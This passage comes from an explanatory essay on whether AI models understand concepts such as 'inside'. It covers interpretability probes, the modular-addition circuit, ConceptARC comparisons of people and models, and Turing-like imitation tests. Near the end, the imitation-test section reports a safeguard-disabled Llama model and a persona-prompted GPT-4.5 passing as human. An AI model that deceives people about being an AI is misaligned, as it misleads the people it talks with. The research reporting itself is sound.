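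| Qwen3-8B | 99.98 | 53.5 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.95 | 49.9 | 0.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.05 | 56.2 | 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52.83 | 55.3 | 18.1 |

Qwen3-0.6B is the clearest example of why relying on probes is risky. A probe could almost always identify from the model's hidden states whether a question was about direction or distance. But the model got half of the yes/no questions right and almost never got both a question and its opposite right, so it must have given the same answer to both nearly every time, for example by agreeing that one ward is east of another and also west of it.

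The probe's task was easy because the words "west" and "close" appear in the questions. A harder test trained the probe on questions about north and south and evaluated it on questions about east and west, with similar splits for the other concepts. Accuracy for the Llama and Qwen models was still between 80% and 83%, so their hidden states must record something that the different direction words have in common. But recognizing that a question is about direction is a small part of understanding direction.

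Radouane and colleagues also tested whether the models could connect the words to measurements. They put the wards' coordinates, the distance between them and the compass bearing into the prompt, and stated that "close" meant no more than 47.76 kilometres. A person could then answer a question about distance by comparing two numbers. No model improved by more than about two percentage points on average. All the models were small, with at most eight billion weights, so their failures are a poor guide to what leading systems can do.

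### Three kinds of understanding

In their article for the journal *Philosophical Studies*, Beckmann and Queloz argue that internal mechanisms can indicate understanding of different grades. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the many appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its strongest values only for that bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
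- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as where the bridge is, and can keep track of changes. Othello-GPT's record of the board is their main example.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

Their example of a principle is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from zero after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113, or 13. The network first memorized the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right.

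Nanda's team worked out what had changed. The network had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle, so that adding two numbers meant making one rotation after the other. It combined them with rules from trigonometry such as:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

To add a and b, the network in effect gives each possible answer c a score of cos[2πk(a + b − c)/113], where k sets the speed of the rotation. The right answer always scores 1. With k = 1, the numbers next to it score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably from the right answer. With k = 20, they score only 0.44, but some more distant numbers score close to 1. The network adds the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

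The researchers confirmed this by ablation: they switched off the parts of the network that carry out this procedure, then switched off everything else instead, and measured how well the network did each time. A table of memorized sums would not contain new sums, whereas this procedure works for every pair of numbers. Researchers therefore know from the network's mechanism, as well as its scores, that it resembles the program EQUATION more than LOOK-UP.

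### Objections to reading understanding from mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise a serious difficulty. Large models use a "motley mix" of many mechanisms at once, and some are much better than others. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. In other cases a crude mechanism overrides a good one. Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. So finding a mechanism for a concept shows that a model can use the concept, but not that the model usually does.

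Wu accepts much of the evidence but draws limited conclusions from it. The circuit for modular addition is good evidence that the network can add any two numbers in its range, but it does not show that the network could work out a different operation from a few examples. Wu also notes that forcing the bridge feature far beyond its normal values does not by itself show how the model normally recognizes the bridge.

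Another objection is that features may not be concepts at all. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) confirms that researchers can extract meaningful features and use them to steer a model's text, but suggests that the features in well-known demonstrations may not be typical. It calls for evidence that a feature functions as a concept, beyond having a description that people find natural. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) questions the assumption that a concept corresponds to a feature inside the model.

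Friedman and Duede (2026) go further in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that methods for finding beliefs, desires or intentions inside a model are too fragile to answer such questions, and that interpretability should be grounded in behaviour. If the same holds for concepts, a feature for "inside" would be weak evidence of understanding unless the model also handled containment well across many problems. This objection applies less to the Othello-GPT and modular addition studies, which tested the internal structures they found by measuring how those structures affected behaviour.

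### Knowing what to look for

Internal evidence is most useful when two explanations predict the same answers. In the stripe task, a model that keeps the topmost stripe and one that keeps the first number other than 0 produce the same grid whenever every stripe has its own colour. If researchers could alter the model's record of a stripe's position without altering its colour, they could see whether the answer changed. Researchers who know a model's mechanism can also predict what it will do in cases that nobody has tested.

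Researchers can find only what they have some idea how to look for. To train a probe for "inside", they must first decide which examples count as inside, including awkward ones such as a shape that touches the edge of its container. The first linear probes of Othello-GPT failed because the researchers had labelled pieces as black or white, while the model represented them as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Researchers who stopped there might have concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board.

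Interpreting the findings also requires a theory of concepts. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that their networks may have failed the causality test because the networks represent "horizontal oval" as a separate unit, alongside "horizontal" and "oval". Whether such a network meets Fodor's conditions depends on whether representing a horizontal oval also involves representing an oval. Someone who thinks of a concept as an ability to sort things correctly would not need to settle this, because the networks labelled about 98% of the pictures correctly.

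## Whether the human comparison is fair

Researchers usually judge a model's score on these tests by comparing it with people's scores, which depend heavily on the procedure. On ConceptARC, people solved about 91% of the grids when they had three attempts at each, and 73% when Beger and colleagues counted only the first attempt. A model that solves 77% is well behind people if they get three attempts, but slightly ahead if only their first attempt counts.

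### One attempt or three

For individual concepts the difference can be even larger. These are the percentages of grids solved, with o3 reading the grids as text and using Python:

| Concept | People, three attempts | People, first attempt | o3, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 88 | 61 | 80 |
| Inside and Outside | 91 | 68 | 80 |
| Same and Different | 88 | 68 | 83 |
| Extend To Boundary | 93 | 81 | 90 |
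| Clean Up | 97 | 89 | 47 |
| Average of all 16 | 91 | 73 | 76 |

The o3 model scores higher than people on at least ten of the 16 concepts when only people's first attempts count, but on none when people get three attempts.

Comparing o3's one attempt with people's three is plainly unfair to o3, but counting only first attempts penalises people who find the rule but colour one cell wrongly, a slip they can correct on the second attempt. If the two human averages describe the same people, those people went on to solve about two-thirds of the grids they first got wrong (18 of 27 percentage points). They presumably knew their first answer was wrong, which gave them a reason to look for a slip or try another rule. Three independent runs of a model would not include that hint.

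However, the two averages may come from different groups of people. The 91% comes from 415 participants whom Moskvichev and colleagues recruited through Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The 73% comes from unpublished data from the same study, for which Beger and colleagues mention only Prolific and give no exclusion rules. Differences between the participants could therefore explain some of the gap.

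Exclusions matter because participants from the two recruitment platforms were very different. Moskvichev and colleagues removed 63 of the 267 people from Mechanical Turk (24%) and only four of the 215 from Prolific (2%), mostly for empty or nonsensical explanations. If those 67 people had solved 20% of their grids, including them would have lowered the human average from 91% to about 81%.

Removing participants who ignored the instructions was reasonable, since someone who isn't trying reveals little about what people can do. But researchers seldom make the same allowance for models. The standard scoring rejects a correct grid if its rows have brackets around them, which lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by about 12 percentage points in one setting. A comparison favours people if it excludes them for ignoring the instructions but marks a model wrong for the same fault.

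The human level on the original ARC tasks is just as uncertain. Moskvichev and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 95 people averaged about 84% on 40 of the public tasks. Beger and colleagues cite a later average of 64% on the whole public evaluation set. A program that solved 75% of the tasks could be above or below human level, depending on which study its developers cited.

### Pictures for people, numbers for models

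People saw the ConceptARC grids as coloured pictures, while the models did well only when given the grids as rows of numbers. An ARC grid can have up to 900 cells, and a person given that many digits would struggle to see that the 3s form a rectangle. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that people have a highly evolved visual system to help with these puzzles, which none of the solvers they tested had.

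People might also use numerical shortcuts if they had to read numbers. Beger and colleagues accept this and note that nobody has tested it. They reply that other researchers had treated high scores on the number version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the models' stated rules are evidence against this claim regardless of what people would do with the same input.

The reply is right that a model that removes the shapes with the lowest colour numbers has not used "top" and "bottom", even if a person reading digits would have done the same. But it doesn't establish that models are more inclined than people to use shortcuts. To test that, researchers would need the rules given by people who had read the grids as numbers.

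Whether people and models should get the problems in the same format depends on the purpose of the comparison. If researchers want to know whether each can reason about containment, each should get the format it reads best. If they want to know whether a model could do a job that involves looking at diagrams, reading diagrams is part of the ability being tested, so failures with images should count as failures.

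### Abilities that a test can hide

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, in which neither side fails because of a constraint unrelated to the ability being tested. He recommends giving machines the limits that people have, giving people the limits that machines have, or adapting the task to each. For example, an image classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list even when a picture looks like static, while a person can call it static. Researchers could give people the same list before comparing their answers with the machine's.

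A requirement that a test adds to the ability it measures is called an auxiliary task demand. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank demonstrated its effect in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, explain how the experiment worked. One version showed a model two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked it to reply with the number of the better one. The other version asked nothing. The researchers calculated the probability that the model gave to each sentence and counted the model as correct if

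log P(Every child has studied) > log P(Every child have studied)

The second method often gave better results. A small model could favour grammatical sentences when it predicted text but fail when asked directly which sentence was better. Hu and Frank conclude that judging grammar explicitly is an extra demand, separate from sensitivity to grammar.

The probability method can also overstate a model's ability. A model might give the first sentence a higher probability just because "child has" is a more common pair of words than "child have". A sentence such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" would be a better test, because "cabinet", the noun next to the verb, favours the wrong form, "is".

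Unequal instructions can have a similar effect. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2022 study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues in which people outperformed language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts in 2023, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The original comparison had partly measured the difference in preparation for the task.

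### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

Anthropomorphic bias means crediting a machine with human qualities without good evidence. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two kinds of the opposite error, anthropocentric bias, which means holding a machine to human standards without justifying them.

The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. They think researchers readily doubt a language model's successes but seldom ask whether something unrelated to the ability caused its failures. They name two such causes besides task demands.

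A limit on computation during the test can make the comparison unfair. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more repetitions it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. The weights and the question had not changed, so the first answer was a poor guide to what the model could work out.

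The other cause is interference between mechanisms. The small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 developed its general procedure while its memorized answers were still active. Those answers kept its score on new sums low until further training removed them.

Millière and Rathkopf call the second kind of bias mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one, even when the model does as well as people or better. The addition network is a good counterexample, because no one adds by rotating around a circle, yet the method works for every pair of numbers in its range. On their account, a giant table of memorized sums would lack competence because it could not handle new sums, not because its method is unfamiliar.

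Evaluators risk using auxiliary factors to excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that the counting needed for analogies in shuffled alphabets may be such a factor, but Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting. Millière and Rathkopf would decide whether a demand is auxiliary by checking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from other parts, which usually requires looking inside the model. Without such evidence, the best an evaluator can do is remove the suspected demand, see whether the failure disappears, and check that the change has not revealed part of the answer.

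Critics may reply that human cognition is the only available yardstick, because it is the only undisputed example of language-driven thought and the models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they want researchers to treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions that every mind must meet. For example, an evaluator might start with the human concept of "inside", find that a model tracks paths to the edge of the grid, and revise the description of the ability so that it covers both.

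Such revisions need a limit, or "understanding containment" could come to mean whatever a model does. One limit is to require that the model's ability generalize. There is a good case that a path-tracking model understands containment on a grid if it handles nested shapes, open shapes and mazes, but a poor one if it handles only rectangles, however the evaluator describes its method.

### How the test setup changes a score

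A model's score depends on the procedure as well. The pre-release version of o3 that scored about 88% on 100 non-public ARC tasks scored only 76% on them at a lower reasoning effort. Beger and colleagues found an even larger effect for o4-mini, another of OpenAI's reasoning models. These are the percentages of ConceptARC grids that the two models solved as text:

| Model | Low effort | Low effort with Python | Medium effort | Medium effort with Python |
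|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| o4-mini | 52.1 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 77.7 |

At low effort without Python, o4-mini scored 52.1%, which was 16 points behind o3 and 21 behind people's first attempts. At medium effort with Python, it was slightly ahead of both. Most of the gain came from the extra reasoning, which added 19 points alone, while Python alone added five. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the 52.1% understated what it could do. Some of the shortfall was due only to formatting. The low-effort score rises to 59.6% if correct grids in the wrong format count.

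However, a higher score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the concepts. Without Python, the extra reasoning effort raised o3's accuracy by about nine points. But the published percentages imply that the share of grids for which it stated the intended rule rose only from about 54% to 55%, while the share for which it stated an unintended rule rose from about 21% to 28%. The extra reasoning seems mostly to have helped o3 find rules that fit the demonstrations but weren't what the designer had in mind.

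Human results need careful interpretation too. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces fixed puzzles with small interactive environments that have no instructions, so the solver has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. At launch, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. That score applies only to the models and test setup of that month, not to later systems.

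Although people could solve every environment, any one person may not have been able to solve them all. People also took the test on a screen, a setup that suits human eyes and hands.

### Passing for human

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation while a human judge tries to detect it. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues extended the idea to six tasks in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. A judge usually saw one answer, such as a caption for a photograph, and had to decide whether a person or a machine had produced it.

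Their preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, defines a detectability score as the average of two rates: how often judges recognized human answers as human, and how often they recognized machine answers as machine-made. A score of 1 means that judges were always right, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. These are the results for the three language tasks:

| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Detectability |
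|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning a picture | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Associating one word with another | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |

The machines came close to passing, although many were already old when the preprint appeared. Zhang and colleagues state that they are measuring imitation and take no position on whether such tests measure intelligence. Their results give several reasons to distinguish imitation from intelligence.

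Some very simple systems imitated people quite well. In one task, people and machines named the dominant colour of a picture. A basic calculation from the picture's average colour fooled the judges 34% of the time, though it clearly doesn't understand colour. Word2Vec, which represents each word only as a fixed list of numbers, passed for human in 42% of its word associations.

Models that gave better answers did not always imitate people better. The image-captioning model GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP imitated people better. Among the chatbots, the older BlenderBot was slightly harder to detect than ChatGPT-3.5.

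A system can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding. When judges could question a person and GPT-3.5 live, they identified the machine every time, partly because it sometimes declined a question and explained that it was an AI program. In a follow-up with a Llama model whose safeguards the researchers had disabled, the judges sometimes got it wrong. Removing the safeguards made the model better at passing as human, but it is hard to see how it could have improved the model's grasp of any concept.

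According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges in live three-way chats took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona, and far less often when it didn't. Both versions had the same weights, and the persona mainly changed how the model presented itself rather than whatever it understood about the topics of conversation.

### Whether understanding has to be humanlike

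Even if imitation is the wrong test, it may still be desirable for AI systems to share human concepts. Beger and colleagues argue that a system has to grasp the abstractions people use to generalize and explain its reasoning in ways people can follow. Mitchell similarly writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that knowing how far human and machine understanding agree is essential for predicting how these systems will generalize.

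Suppose someone tells a household robot to keep the cat's food "inside" the pantry. A person can predict what another person would do if the pantry door were open or the food were in a box on the pantry floor. The same prediction works for the robot only if it applies "inside" as people do in those cases. If the robot has learned to put food wherever the light is dim, it may store the food correctly for weeks and then put it under the bed because it is dim there too.

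For a system to be predictable, this argument requires only that it sort new cases as people do, not that it use their method. Gemini's rule about black areas connected to the edge of the grid agrees with the human idea of "outside" for closed shapes, so a person could predict the results without knowing how Gemini got them. An explanation also has to use terms the listener recognizes, so "It is outside the shape" is easier to use than a description of connected cells.

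Others think the human standard is holding research back. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They question several assumptions behind these terms, including that models have to reason in natural language and that benchmarks made for people suit models. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a 2026 article in *Science* similarly objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person, a habit that has continued after the Turing test fell out of use as a formal benchmark.

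Some of the strongest evidence that a system may understand in its own way comes from mathematics. The AI model that solved Erdős's unit distance problem combined two areas of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried.

A correct ARC grid may come from a bad rule, whereas a mathematical solution must be valid at every step. A system that can produce such a solution can use the relevant concepts in unfamiliar ways, so it meets Odouard and Mitchell's criterion, at least in that area of mathematics. It would be odd to deny this just because the system's method was unusual.

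A proof can be correct without giving mathematicians the insight they wanted from it. People learn little from a proof whose ideas they can't follow, which supports the case for usable explanations. But the system that found the proof may still have understood it, just as a lecturer can know a subject well and explain it badly.

How much a system needs to share human concepts therefore depends partly on how people will check its work. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar reasoning can be desirable, for example when a system looks for new patterns in protein sequences, where laboratory experiments can test its predictions. People can also safely accept a proof that a computer has checked step by step, even if its method is unfamiliar. The robot's owner has no such check and has to rely on "inside" meaning the same thing to the robot as to the owner.
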